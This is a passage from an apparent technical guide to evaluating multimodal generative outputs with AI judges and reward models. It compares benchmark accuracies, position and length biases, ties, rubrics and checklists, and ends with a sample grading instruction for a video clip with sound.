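A model can call a perception model as a tool to look for what it needs, instead of relying on a description written before anyone knew the question. *OmniGAIA* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with direct perception on 360 tasks that combine images, video or audio with web searches. It measured how well models solve the tasks, not how well they judge answers, but a judge that has to check an answer against a recording does much of the same work.

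Gemini 3 Flash solved 51.7% of the tasks when it took in all the media directly. It solved 50.0% with a tool for the sound, 43.3% with a tool for the pictures, and 46.4% with tools for both. Its tool calls also rose from 4.4 per task to between 6.8 and 9.4 in these three setups. Direct perception was therefore at least as accurate as using the tools, with the clearest advantage for pictures.

The results were the opposite for the weaker Qwen3-Omni, which solved 13.3% of the tasks on its own. When the vision-language model Qwen3-VL did the reasoning and used Qwen3-Omni only for audio, the pair solved 18.1%. A text-only Qwen3 that used Qwen3-Omni for both vision and audio solved 17.2%. With 360 tasks, these differences of four or five points could be partly due to chance, and they came from the easier tasks. Qwen3-Omni did slightly better alone on the hardest ones. As in the caption experiments,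 splitting perception from reasoning helps when the omni-modal model is the weaker reasoner.

### One judge across seven tasks

Jin and colleagues' nine-task benchmark is also called Omni-RewardBench, but it is a different dataset and includes generated outputs. It has 3,725 human-labelled pairs, each with a written criterion that the judge must use to choose the better output.

With ties allowed, GPT-4o averages 67.8% on the seven tasks without audio, compared with 66.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jin and colleagues name Claude the strongest commercial judge, but its overall score covers only those seven tasks, while GPT-4o's overall score of 64.6% also includes the two audio tasks. For those two, they used a separate audio version of GPT-4o.

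The same seven tasks allow a fair test of whether adding audio makes a model a worse judge of everything else. With ties allowed, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B averages 53.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B averages 55.8%. Without ties, they average 66.9% and 67.4%. The table shows their results without ties, along with the best specialist and the best of 30 general models for each task.

| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Best specialist | Best general model |
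|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 82.8% | 80.9% | 68.9% | 88.3% |
| Answers about images | 68.1% | 66.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% |
| Answers about video | 78.2% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Generated images | 65.5% | 65.5% | 73.7% | 72.8% |
| Generated video | 63.1% | 64.6% | 79.8% | 74.9% |
| Generated 3D objects | 56.4% | 64.8% | 70.5% | 79.2% |
| Edited images | 54.1% | 50.7% | 60.9% | 73.9% |

The omni-modal model was ahead on three tasks, level on one and behind on three. Its average was lower only because of 3D objects, and without that task it would lead by 0.8 points. The gap was wider when ties were allowed, largely because of answers about video, where the omni-modal model scored 56.7% and its sibling 68.4%. The two were almost level on video without ties, so the omni-modal model may have been worse at deciding when two answers are equally good.

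A second pair of related models gives a similar result. On the seven tasks without ties, MiniCPM-o-2.6, which takes audio, averages 62.1%, and MiniCPM-V-2.6, which doesn't, averages 61.4%. These two models are less closely matched than the first pair because the one with audio has a newer language model. Neither comparison is a reason to avoid an omni-modal judge for work that involves no sound. Differences in general ability are much larger, with Qwen2.5-VL-72B averaging 74.0%.

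A model that accepts audio can still be poor at judging it. In the text-to-audio task, the judge compares two clips generated from the same description and picks the better one. The six general models that accept audio averaged 52.6% without ties, against 50% for guessing. With ties they averaged 34.8%, against 33%. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best without ties at 60.9%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 40.7%. The same six models averaged 66.4% when they judged text answers about audio clips. They could apparently recognise what a clip contained but not tell which of two clips rendered a description better. Better scores are possible, since a model that Jin and colleagues trained reached 66.4% on text-to-audio.

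### Where specialists lead

Specialists scored highest on generated images and generated video. On video, UnifiedReward, a reward model trained on both images and video, came first, 4.9 points ahead of the best general model, GPT-4o-mini. Even PickScore, a small scorer of still images, reached 76.0% on video and beat all 30 general models. On images, the specialist HPSv2 led by only 0.9 points, and it had an advantage because some of the test images came from HPDv2, the dataset built to train HPSv2.

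The same models did badly outside their field. PickScore and HPSv2 both scored 49.2% on text answers, no better than chance. UnifiedReward scored 46.9% on edited images, where GPT-4o scored 73.9%. Grading an edit means comparing the new picture with the original and with an instruction, and a model that has learned what people like in a finished picture has little basis for that comparison.

Accuracy with ties is inflated for specialists that return a number. These models never declare a tie, so Jin and colleagues treated two outputs as tied when their scores differed by less than a threshold, and chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy against the human labels. A developer who doesn't yet have those labels can't choose a threshold that way.

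Older benchmarks with only text and images had already given mixed results. On VL-RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark focused on invented visual details and difficult reasoning, the general models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o scored 67.2% and 65.8%, while the large open model Qwen2-VL-72B scored 39.5%. Skywork-VL-Reward, a purpose-built reward model, scored 73.1%. Its advantage came from general questions and invented details; on reasoning it scored 61.0%, below GPT-4o's 70.5%.

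The first Multimodal RewardBench, which Yasunaga and colleagues released in February 2025, has 5,211 pairs of answers to prompts with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared first place at 72%. They scored above 85% on short questions about pictures, but only 55% and 65% on code, and about 60% on recognising hateful memes. Newer models have replaced these judges, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But they show that a judge's overall score can be far from its score on a particular task, so a developer who wanted a judge for chart-drawing code would have learned little from the 72%.

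### Newer judges on a mixed output

Most judges in these comparisons date from 2024 or 2025. Both benchmarks named Omni-RewardBench tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and the newest omni-modal models score more than twice as high as that model on OmniVideoBench. A near-tie in 2025 between judges given captions and judges that listen to the audio directly is therefore weak evidence about a choice made at the end of 2026.

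Hyeon, Lee and colleagues used more recent judges in *What Comes Next?* (September 2026). Their benchmark, Omni-StoryBench, has 900 page turns from children's books. Given one page and a brief for the next, a system has to produce the next illustration, the narration and a line of speech for one of the characters. They tested 32 systems and used twelve judges. Three text-only models graded the narration, three vision-language models the illustration and three audio-language models the speech. Three omni-modal models (Qwen3-Omni, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and Gemma 4 12B) graded the whole page. Twenty-four people also rated the systems' outputs for ten of the page turns.

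The figures below are Spearman correlations. The middle columns compare how the 32 systems rank on average, and the last column compares two judges' scores for individual outputs.

| Output | Type of judge | Systems: judges and people | Systems: two judges | Single outputs: two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narration | text-only | 0.86 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.87 to 0.89 |
| Picture | vision-language | 0.88 | 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.80 to 0.86 |
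| Speech | audio-language | 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.73 | 0.11 to 0.35 |
| Whole page | omni-modal | 0.88 | 0.91 to 0.96 | 0.58 to 0.71 |

The omni-modal judges ranked the systems about as people did, and matched people's rankings as well as the single-modality judges of text and pictures did. They agreed less with each other on individual pages, and that agreement matters more if a developer wants to reject a particular page or reward it in training. The comparison with people is also rough, because each system had about five human ratings for each type of output. When Hyeon and colleagues restricted the judges to the ten page turns that people rated, the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.81 for the whole page and 0.55 for speech.

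The speech judges are the weakest, and although they specialise in audio, they did not judge it dependably. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average scores for the same recordings were 8.3, 5.9 and 4.7. People didn't agree well about the speech either, and 73% of their scores were a 7 or an 8. The clips were short and may not have differed much.

An omni-modal judge could in principle make separate speech judges unnecessary, but there is little sign that speech had much effect on the whole-page scores from these three. Hyeon and colleagues correlated the whole-page score with each part's score, controlling for the other two parts. The correlation was 0.92 for text, 0.64 for the picture and 0.12 for speech. The judges may have made little use of the sound, as Qwen2.5-Omni-7B did with the splashing water, or they may have used it properly but the speech scores were too unreliable to correlate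 with anything. When missing outputs counted as zero, the correlation rose to 0.34 for speech and fell to 0.38 for the picture, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Hyeon and colleagues also computed three automatic scores: BERTScore for the narration, the CLIP similarity of the picture to the original illustration, and the accuracy of the voice's emotion, speed, pitch and gender. Ranking by these scores alone moved Dynin-Omni from 15th place to first, although it belongs to the group of four systems that people rated lowest on average. Each score may be sound for the property it measures, but their average was a poor substitute for a judge of the whole page.

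### When a text-only judge is enough

A judge doesn't need to see or hear the recordings if people have already checked the correct answer against them. In OmniGAIA, three graduate reviewers did this for each task's short answer, and the text-only model DeepSeek-V3.2 decides whether a new answer means the same thing. Exact matching would reject some correct answers, because the same name, date or amount can be written in many ways. Comparing answers is far easier than the task itself, which Gemini 3 Pro, the best model Li and colleagues tested, solved only 62.5% of the time.

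A matching answer doesn't prove that the model understood the recording. Yasunaga and colleagues had experts read worked solutions that ended in the correct answer to college-level and mathematical questions about images. They discarded about 40% of the solutions because the experts found flaws in the reasoning. A judge that compares only final answers would have passed all the flawed solutions. If the explanation matters, as it does in teaching or in training a model to reason, the judge has to check it against the image.

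References also work less well when many different outputs would be good. In Omni-StoryBench, the text judges were given the book's original narration and told not to penalise different wording. The original narrations average 107 characters. Three large models averaged more than 200, often adding details that didn't suit the books' plain style, and still received high scores. BERTScore, which compares the text with the original more strictly, gave them only a small advantage. Hyeon and colleagues found that adjusting for length hardly changed the ranking of the systems, so the extra words don't explain why the large models ranked higher. But a developer who wants short narration would have to include that in the judge's instructions.

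### Which judge for which task

The recommendations below are based on these results where a comparison exists. No study here compared captions with direct listening for judging timing or tone of voice, so that row is based on what a caption is likely to leave out.

| Task | Preferable judge | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers with a reliable reference | Text-only judge with the reference | The reference already contains what the judge would need to see or hear | Passes correct answers with faulty reasoning |
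| Open answers about a recording, with a strong omni-modal model available | Omni-modal judge | About as accurate as the best caption-fed judge, with no captioning step | May neglect one of the inputs |
| The same, with only small omni-modal models available | Larger vision-language judge with good audio captions | Better reasoning outweighed direct hearing in the 2025 tests | Can't recover what the caption omits |
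| Timing of sound against picture, or tone of voice | Omni-modal judge, with a specialist for timing | Ordinary captions rarely record either | Agreement with people may be low |
| Many generated images or videos, graded for general preference | Specialist reward model | Highest accuracy for video, and cheap to run | Close to chance on unfamiliar tasks |
| Edited images, 3D objects or images against a custom criterion | Strong general vision-language judge | Well ahead of specialists on edits and 3D objects | Costs more per output |
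| Generated sound effects | Human raters, or a reward model trained and tested for the purpose | General models averaged 52.6% on pairs | Newer models may do better, but need testing first |
| Ranking systems that produce text, pictures and speech together | Omni-modal judge, plus a separate check of the speech | Matches people's ranking of systems well | The overall score may barely reflect the speech |

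## Choosing scores, pairs, rubrics or checklists for the grading task

After choosing a judge, a developer must decide what kind of verdict to ask for. The judge could score the Veo 3 bedroom clip on its own or choose between it and the Sora 2 clip. It could give one overall verdict or assess several criteria. A *rubric* lists the criteria and describes what earns a high or low score on each. A *checklist* breaks the task into yes-or-no questions, usually written for one particular prompt.

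### Scores or pairs

Direct scoring takes less compute when there are many outputs. Ten clips need ten scores, but they form 45 pairs, or 90 judgments if the judge compares each pair in both orders, and each comparison prompt has to include two clips. Scores can also show that both clips are bad. However, pairwise comparison doesn't require the judge to apply a consistent standard for what counts as a 3 or a 4.

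When Chen and colleagues tested vision-language judges in 2024, comparing pairs of answers was the only method that worked well. Excluding ties, GPT-4V picked people's preferred answer in 77% of pairs, but the Pearson correlation between its scores and people's was only 0.49, and for Gemini it was 0.30. Gemini gave most answers about 4 out of 5 and seldom gave a 1 or a 2. The judges also did poorly when ranking a whole batch of answers at once. Because the study used a different measure for each method, it doesn't show how much a developer would gain by switching from scores to pairs.

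A fairer test turns the scores into choices by counting the higher-scoring output as the winner. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) did this for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 4,900 records with screenshots, which people had rated from 1 to 7. At least on this task, these recent judges still did slightly better with pairwise comparison than with direct scoring, by 0 to 4 percentage points depending on the measure.

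Pairs help most when scores are too coarse to separate outputs that the judge can tell apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a text judge gave both answers the same score in 60% of 7,000 pairs, but called only 4% a tie when it compared them directly. The reference labels preferred one answer in 3,662 of the pairs with equal scores. When the judge compared the answers in these pairs, it named a winner in 98% of them, and its accuracy was 78.5%. A compromise is to show two outputs side by side and ask for a score for each. In *MENLO* (2025), this raised accuracy on preferences between text answers by up to 18 points over scoring each answer alone.

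Some judges do worse when comparing pairs than when scoring each item separately. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to judge from transcripts how successful recorded conversations had been. Its separate scores put two conversations in the right order 66.4% of the time, but its direct comparisons were right only 52.2% of the time, because it tended to pick whichever conversation came first. Comparison can also magnify a difference that shouldn't count. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) added a second of silence to each end of a speech clip. The scores from one judge, UniSRM, hardly changed, but in direct comparisons it preferred the padded clip only about 7% of the time.

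### When the two orders disagree

A judge that favours one position can reverse the result of an evaluation. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a judge compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The human edit won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. Other judges favour the second position, so a developer can't assume which position a new judge will favour. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared text summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected 908 of its verdicts. In 794 of these, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and in only one did it choose whichever came first.

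The usual remedy is to run every comparison twice. Suppose a judge sees the Sora 2 clip first and chooses it. The developer swaps the clips, and the judge chooses the Veo 3 clip, which now comes first. It has preferred each clip once, so the two verdicts don't establish a winner. The possible results are:

| Verdict with Sora 2 first | Verdict with Veo 3 first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | Sora 2 | Sora 2 wins |
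| Sora 2 | Veo 3 | Unresolved: the first clip won both times |
| Veo 3 | Sora 2 | Unresolved: the second clip won both times |
| Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Sora 2 | Tie | Unresolved under a strict rule, Sora 2 under a lenient one |

Discarding verdicts that change when the order is swapped leaves few usable verdicts for some judges. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) had judges compare pairs of edited images in both orders. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same verdict both times for 90% of the pairs and GPT-5.5 for 85%, but Qwen3.5-Plus did so for only 35%. The pairs with consistent verdicts are probably easier, so a developer who reports accuracy on them should also report how many pairs were left out.

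If the judge's software returns probabilities, a developer may be able to recover a preference from a pair that the strict rule would discard. Suppose the judge gives Sora 2 a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are 2.20 and −0.41. If position adds an amount b to the log-odds of the first clip and subtracts the same amount when that clip comes second, the real preference d satisfies

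d + b = 2.20 and d − b = −0.41.

This gives d = 0.90 and b = 1.30. A d of 0.90 corresponds to a 71% chance that Sora 2 is better. The calculation assumes position has the same effect in both orders, which is more plausible as an average over many pairs than for any single pair. *BayesJudge* uses swapped pairs to estimate this kind of position effect for each judge.

### Whether to allow ties

A tie option is useful for evaluation, because people often see no difference between two outputs, and forcing a choice gives more influence to the order in which the outputs appear. It is less useful for selecting one output to keep, since the developer needs a winner. In the 2024 tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4V declared ties about as often as people did, while Gemini and LLaVA nearly always named a winner. The instruction should therefore define a tie, for example as a pair in which the judge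 can't name any difference that would matter to a viewer. A developer should then compare how often the judge and people declare ties. A large gap is an early sign of a problem, as results for GPT-4o show.

### One verdict or several criteria

*Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether criteria help judges on 15 combinations of input and output. Five are understanding tasks, such as answering questions about a video, and ten are generation tasks, such as making sound for a video or editing a recording. Each combination has 100 prompts, for a total of 1,500. Four models responded to every prompt, which gave 6,000 outputs to score and 3,000 pairs to compare. The five judges were GPT-4o and four Google models, and human annotators graded the same material.

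The judges either gave one overall verdict, used a rubric, or used a rubric with checklists. With the rubric, they gave separate verdicts on relevance, trustworthiness, creativity, clarity, coherence and completeness. The third method also gave them a checklist for each criterion, with about 19 questions per prompt in total. Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted the questions, and people selected and refined them. The table shows how often the judges' verdicts matched human verdicts. Guessing would match about 20% of scores and 33% of pairs.

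| Task | Judge | Overall verdict | Rubric | Rubric and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, understanding | GPT-4o | 38% | 40% | 42% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37% | 40% | 55% |
| | Panel of all five | 37% | 37% | 43% |
| Scores, generation | GPT-4o | 32% | 29% | 31% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 36% | 42% |
| | Panel of all five | 25% | 24% | 30% |
| Pairs, understanding | GPT-4o | 61% | 63% | 61% |
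| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61% | 69% | 71% |
| | Panel of all five | 62% | 67% | 67% |
| Pairs, generation | GPT-4o | 53% | 32% | 30% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55% | 53% | 54% |
| | Panel of all five | 55% | 49% | 53% |

The "overall" column isn't fully comparable with the other two, because it measures agreement with people on one overall verdict per item, while the others measure agreement on six separate criteria. The last two columns use the same human labels, so they show the checklist's effect most clearly. The checklist raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's exact agreement on understanding scores by 15 points, but GPT-4o's by only 2. Gemini may have had an advantage because it had drafted the questions.

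Checklists can help by making a vague criterion concrete. One judge gave a plain description of a bell at an Olympic ceremony 4 out of 5 for creativity, but lowered the score to 2, matching the human score, when given a checklist item on whether the answer offered any imaginative interpretation. Checklists can also move a score further from the human one. A model had made a video of guns to go with a popping sound, and the checklist included an item on whether any gunshot appeared "responsibly". Gemini 1.5 Pro treated the guns themselves as harmful and lowered its trustworthiness score from 3 to 2, though the human annotator had given a 5.

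Adding a rubric and then a checklist lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on pairs of generated outputs from 53% to 30%, and most of the drop came with the rubric. One of two explanations Pu and colleagues give is that GPT-4o invented details and failed to distinguish the material in the request from the models' outputs. In one test, the models had to turn a green aurora in a video red and yellow. The annotator saw the new colours in the first result, but GPT-4o reported that both videos were still green and called a tie.

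The other explanation is that some criteria don't suit the task. "Coherence", for example, is hard to define for a sound effect. When two outputs seem equal on such a criterion, people tend to choose the one that is better overall, while model judges tend to give a tie. In one case, GPT-4o passed two soundtracks for a picture of a bass guitar on every question and rated them equal. The annotator chose the first because it was richer, and thought the second was too simple and lacked rhythm.

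The tie rates support this account. With checklists, GPT-4o called a tie in every comparison of edited videos, while people did so in 3%, so its accuracy fell from 78% to 3%. It also called a tie in every comparison of edited images, but people called a tie in 69% of those, so its accuracy rose from 49% to 69% even though it was no longer distinguishing between the images.

Pu and colleagues also found that agreement with people depended more on the kind of output than on the kind of input. Agreement was highest for text and images and lower for video and audio, which they attribute to judges being trained mostly on text and images. The pattern is less clear for individual judges. With checklists, Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores exactly matched people's an average of 55% of the time for text outputs and 34% for audio outputs. Its averages by input type ranged from 37% for video to 53% for images.

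The paper's abstract gives averages of 66.55% for pairs and 42.79% for scores on understanding tasks, and 53.37% and 30.05% on generation tasks. These results come from the panel with checklists, which took a majority vote on pairs and averaged the five judges' scores, so they don't show how well a typical single judge does. On generated outputs, the panel's scores were less likely than any single judge's to match people's scores exactly, but they had a higher correlation with them (0.56, against 0.49 for the best judge). Exact matches were probably rarer because an average such as 3.4 can't equal a whole-number score.

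### Writing and generating criteria

Rubrics have also helped newer judges compare images. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates the criteria from pairs that people have labelled. A model sees both images and the human choice, then writes five rubrics that could explain the choice. A second step checks whether each rubric leads to the same choice. The model revises rubrics that fail and discards those that keep failing. A language model then merges the rest into one rubric for the task.

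On four image benchmarks, these rubrics raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.7 to 6.3 points. For instance, GPT-5's accuracy on the generated images in Hu and colleagues' benchmark rose from 70.5% to 74.7%. The rubrics also reduced position bias, but only those based on human choices reduced it by much. The gap between the two presentation orders was 30 to 35 points without a rubric, 28 to 32 with a rubric the model wrote unaided, and 9 to 10 with human guidance. Developers should therefore collect at least a few human-labelled pairs before generating criteria.

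Adding more criteria doesn't necessarily help. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, found that most generated rubrics for text answers had at least seven criteria. When they removed a few at random and retrained the reward model, accuracy changed by less than half a point. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) discards criteria that don't separate one answer from another. This makes sense for training, where a criterion that every answer meets gives no signal, but an evaluation may still need that criterion to catch a rare failure.

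The wording of each criterion also matters. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) generates criteria with a prompt that requires each item to be a single pass-or-fail check tied to the user's request and prohibits vague words such as "good". "Are there plants in the room?" meets this standard, but "Is the room attractive and realistic?" does not, because it combines two vague questions.

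Once the judge has answered, the developer has to combine the results. *RubricRL* (2025) marks ten criteria per image as 0 or 1 and takes the average, so missing plants lower the score as much as a missing girl. *RubricRM* (2026) gives the criteria different weights. For outputs with several modalities, *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) writes separate criteria for the video, image and audio parts. According to its documentation, some prompts also need a joint check, such as whether sound and video are aligned. Without one, the Veo 3 clip could pass the video and audio criteria even though the sound of typing continues while the hands are still.

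### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that reasons before giving a verdict leaves a record that a developer can check, and may catch errors that a quick verdict would miss. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with M-JudgeBench, which has 3,712 pairs of answers to questions about images. In most pairs, only one answer is right. In the rest, both are right, but one has an error planted in its reasoning.

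GPT-5 scored 56.6% with extended reasoning and 53.9% without it, and GLM-4.5V scored 52.8% with it and 49.0% without it. GLM-4.5V improved most at finding planted mistakes such as copying errors, from 68% to 99%. But when the right answer had short reasoning and the wrong one had long reasoning, its accuracy fell from 46% to 34%. Extended reasoning helped it check details but seems to have made it more likely to trust a long argument.

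Length also influenced other judges, but in different directions. GPT-5 without extended reasoning was right 77% of the time when the correct answer was the longer one and 42% when it was the shorter. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the figures were 40% and 77%. Judges did worst when the correct answer was a bare result, such as "Final Answer: X", and the wrong one had full reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 23% of these cases and GPT-4.1 in 4%. This test exaggerates the problem because it uses only questions on which every model that supplied answers had failed, and the judges may have been unable to solve them too. Still, a developer who has a reliable reference answer should include it in the prompt.

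Long reasoning has a further risk for sound and video, since the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni was slightly worse than the non-reasoning version at transcribing speech and recognising music. Asking the judge for a short list of observations before the verdict is safer than asking for a long argument.

### One sample or several

Running the same prompt several times and combining the results reduces random variation, which can be large for scores. When Huang and colleagues asked judges to rate the same edited images again, GPT-5.5's ratings changed by about one point out of ten on average, Gemini 3.5 Flash's by about 1.4, and Qwen3.5-Plus's by less than half a point. If the variation is independent between runs, averaging four scores halves it.

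But repeating a comparison doesn't remove a consistent error. Qwen3.5-Plus reversed only 10.5% of its choices when it saw the same pair again in the same order, but 60.9% when the order changed. A majority vote over repeated runs in one order would have made its verdicts look dependable without correcting the order bias. A developer who can make only two calls per pair should use the second for the swapped order.

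### A grading instruction for a clip with sound

The instruction below is for scoring one of the bedroom clips. The left column contains the complete text for the judge, and the right column gives the mistake each line is meant to prevent.

| Instruction | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| You will receive a prompt and one video clip with sound that a model made from it. Grade only the clip. | Confusing the request with the output |
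| List what you see and then, separately, what you hear, with times in seconds. If the sound is missing or something is unclear, say so. | Neglecting the soundtrack or inventing details |
| Answer each question below with "yes", "no" or "can't tell", and cite an observation from your list. | Verdicts based on a general impression |
| Is the room a bedroom? Is its style Scandinavian? Are there plants? Is a girl working at a computer? | Rewarding an attractive clip that ignores the prompt |
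| Is the picture free of flicker? Are bodies and objects free of distortion? Is the sound free of clicks and noise? | Letting a good picture hide poor sound, or the reverse |
| When an action is visible, does its sound start and stop with it? | Missing a mismatch, such as typing sounds over still hands |
| A sound may come from outside the picture. The prompt doesn't mention music or speech, so judge any only by whether it suits the scene. | Treating every off-screen voice as an error, or penalising a choice that the prompt left open |
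| Ignore loudness, clip length, watermarks and any claim about who made the clip or how others rated it. | Bias from irrelevant cues: all five of Huang and colleagues' judges gave higher ratings after reading that earlier reviewers had liked an edit |
| Score prompt-following, picture, sound and timing from 1 to 5: 1 is unusable, 3 is usable with clear faults, and 5 has no fault a viewer would notice. | Giving nearly every clip a 4, or hiding a weak soundtrack in a single total |
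| Then give an overall score from 1 to 5. Use your answers as evidence, but don't just count them. | Giving equal scores to all clips that pass every question |
| End with the five scores on one line, in the order above. | Scores that software can't read, or a verdict given before the evidence |

These lines combine remedies from separate studies, and nobody has tested them together, so a developer should check the whole instruction against human grades. Most of the instruction also works for comparing two clips. The judge would answer the questions for both clips and then choose one, or declare a tie if it can't name a difference that would matter to a viewer. The developer would run the comparison with the clips in both orders.

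## Grading images and mixed text-and-image answers

Asking a large model to reason through a list of questions about a picture is slow and expensive, so developers of image generators also use small scorers that return a number almost instantly. These graders measure different things, so one can give a high score to a picture that another scores low.

### How each grader arrives at a score

Suppose a generator draws a still image for the bedroom prompt: a Scandinavian bedroom with plants and a girl working at a computer. CLIPScore measures how closely the picture matches the prompt. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it to grade captions written for photographs, but developers also use it to grade pictures made from text. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. The software shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels,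 and the image network cuts it into 49 squares and condenses them into a list of 512 numbers, v. The text network condenses the prompt into another 512 numbers, c. CLIP's training moved the two lists closer together for real pairs and further apart for mismatched ones. The score is

2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the lists. Hessel and colleagues found that the cosine usually lies between 0 and 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches the scores to a range of about 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30 gives a score of 0.75. A single consumer graphics card can score about 4,000 pairs a minute. However, two short summaries hold little information about which object goes where. A picture with a girl on the bed and plants at the computer contains everything the prompt mentions, so it may score about as well as a correct one.

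CLIPScore also ignores whether people like the picture. ImageReward and PickScore start from similar networks (BLIP and CLIP) and learn from people's choices between two images made from the same prompt. The scorer gives the images scores r₁ and r₂, and training treats the difference as the strength of the preference:

P(first image preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Scores of 3 and 1 give an 88% probability that people will choose the first image. If they chose the second, training lowers the first score and raises the second. The trained scorer can grade a single image.

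In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) replaced the older networks with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model. To allow for unreliable human labels, their scorer predicts a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score, and the formula above is averaged over the possible scores of both images. With means of 3 and 1 and a standard deviation of 2 for each image, the probability falls from 88% to about 73%. Training can therefore widen the spread for a doubtful pair instead of forcing the scores apart. The training data include 1.17 million comparisons, some with real photographs as high-quality examples.

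VQAScore needs no preference data. It is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether a picture shows what the prompt describes. Two pictures that would both get a written "yes" might score 0.93 and 0.71, so ties are rare. Because the model processes the question and the picture together, VQAScore can capture relations between objects that CLIPScore tends to miss.

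A prompted judge usually sees both pictures and writes out its reasoning. Hu and colleagues told their judge to compare two images on criteria such as faithfulness to the image prompt, lettering and overall quality. The judge then gives a score from 1 (the second is much better) to 6 (the first is much better), names the better image and states its confidence. A developer can add a criterion by editing the judge's prompt, whereas the trained scorers would need new data.

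### How Multimodal RewardBench 2 tests them

Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, allows a direct comparison of these methods. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: making an image from text, editing one to three existing images, *interleaved generation*, and reasoning about images. In interleaved generation, the answer mixes text and pictures, as in an illustrated story or how-to guide. In the reasoning task, some answers include sketches or enlarged details as part of the working. The prompts come from 21 sources and the outputs from 23 models and agents.

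For the first three tasks, Hu and colleagues began by removing easy pairs. They used nine models as judges: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, three sizes of Gemma 3, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each model judged every pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts per pair. The researchers dropped a pair if at least 90% of its verdicts agreed, meaning at least 17 of the 18.

Three people then rated each remaining pair. They scored both outputs from 0 to 3 on instruction following, image quality and any lettering, then gave an overall preference. For interleaved answers, they also checked whether recurring characters and objects stayed the same and whether the text matched the pictures. After the disputed and near-tied pairs described earlier were removed, the majority preference became the label.

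The reasoning task has correct answers, so raters checked the reasoning in each answer separately. In every pair, the preferred answer is correct and none of the three raters found a major error in its reasoning. The other answer is wrong in 676 pairs. In the remaining 324, it is correct, but all three raters found a major error in its reasoning.

| Judge | Text to image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
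|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 53.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4% | 57.1% | 48.4% | 47.5% | 50.9% |

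Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored within three points of 50% on three of the four tasks, so it was probably guessing. GPT-4o did little better on reasoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is no longer suitable for evaluating frontier models, although many benchmarks rely on it.

On text-to-image, the small scorers did worse than most of the prompted judges:

| Scorer | Text to image |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.0% |
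| ImageReward | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | 54.7% |
| VQAScore | 58.3% |
| PickScore | 58.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |

The version of VQAScore in this test ran on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 50.4% as a prompted judge. VQAScore, which uses the model's probability of answering "yes", scored nearly eight points higher than asking the model for a written comparison. A developer limited to a small model therefore has reason to try this method before writing a long judging prompt.

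### Scores of later judges

Judges released in 2026 have not clearly overtaken Gemini 3 Pro on this benchmark. *RubricRM* reports 70.8% on text-to-image and 71.7% on editing for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 scored 67.5% and 68.5%, below the older GPT-5. Open models improved the most. Qwen3.5-397B scored 72.7% and 73.7%, compared with 64.1% and 67.3% for Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open judge in the original study. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash reached 70.8% on text-to-image.

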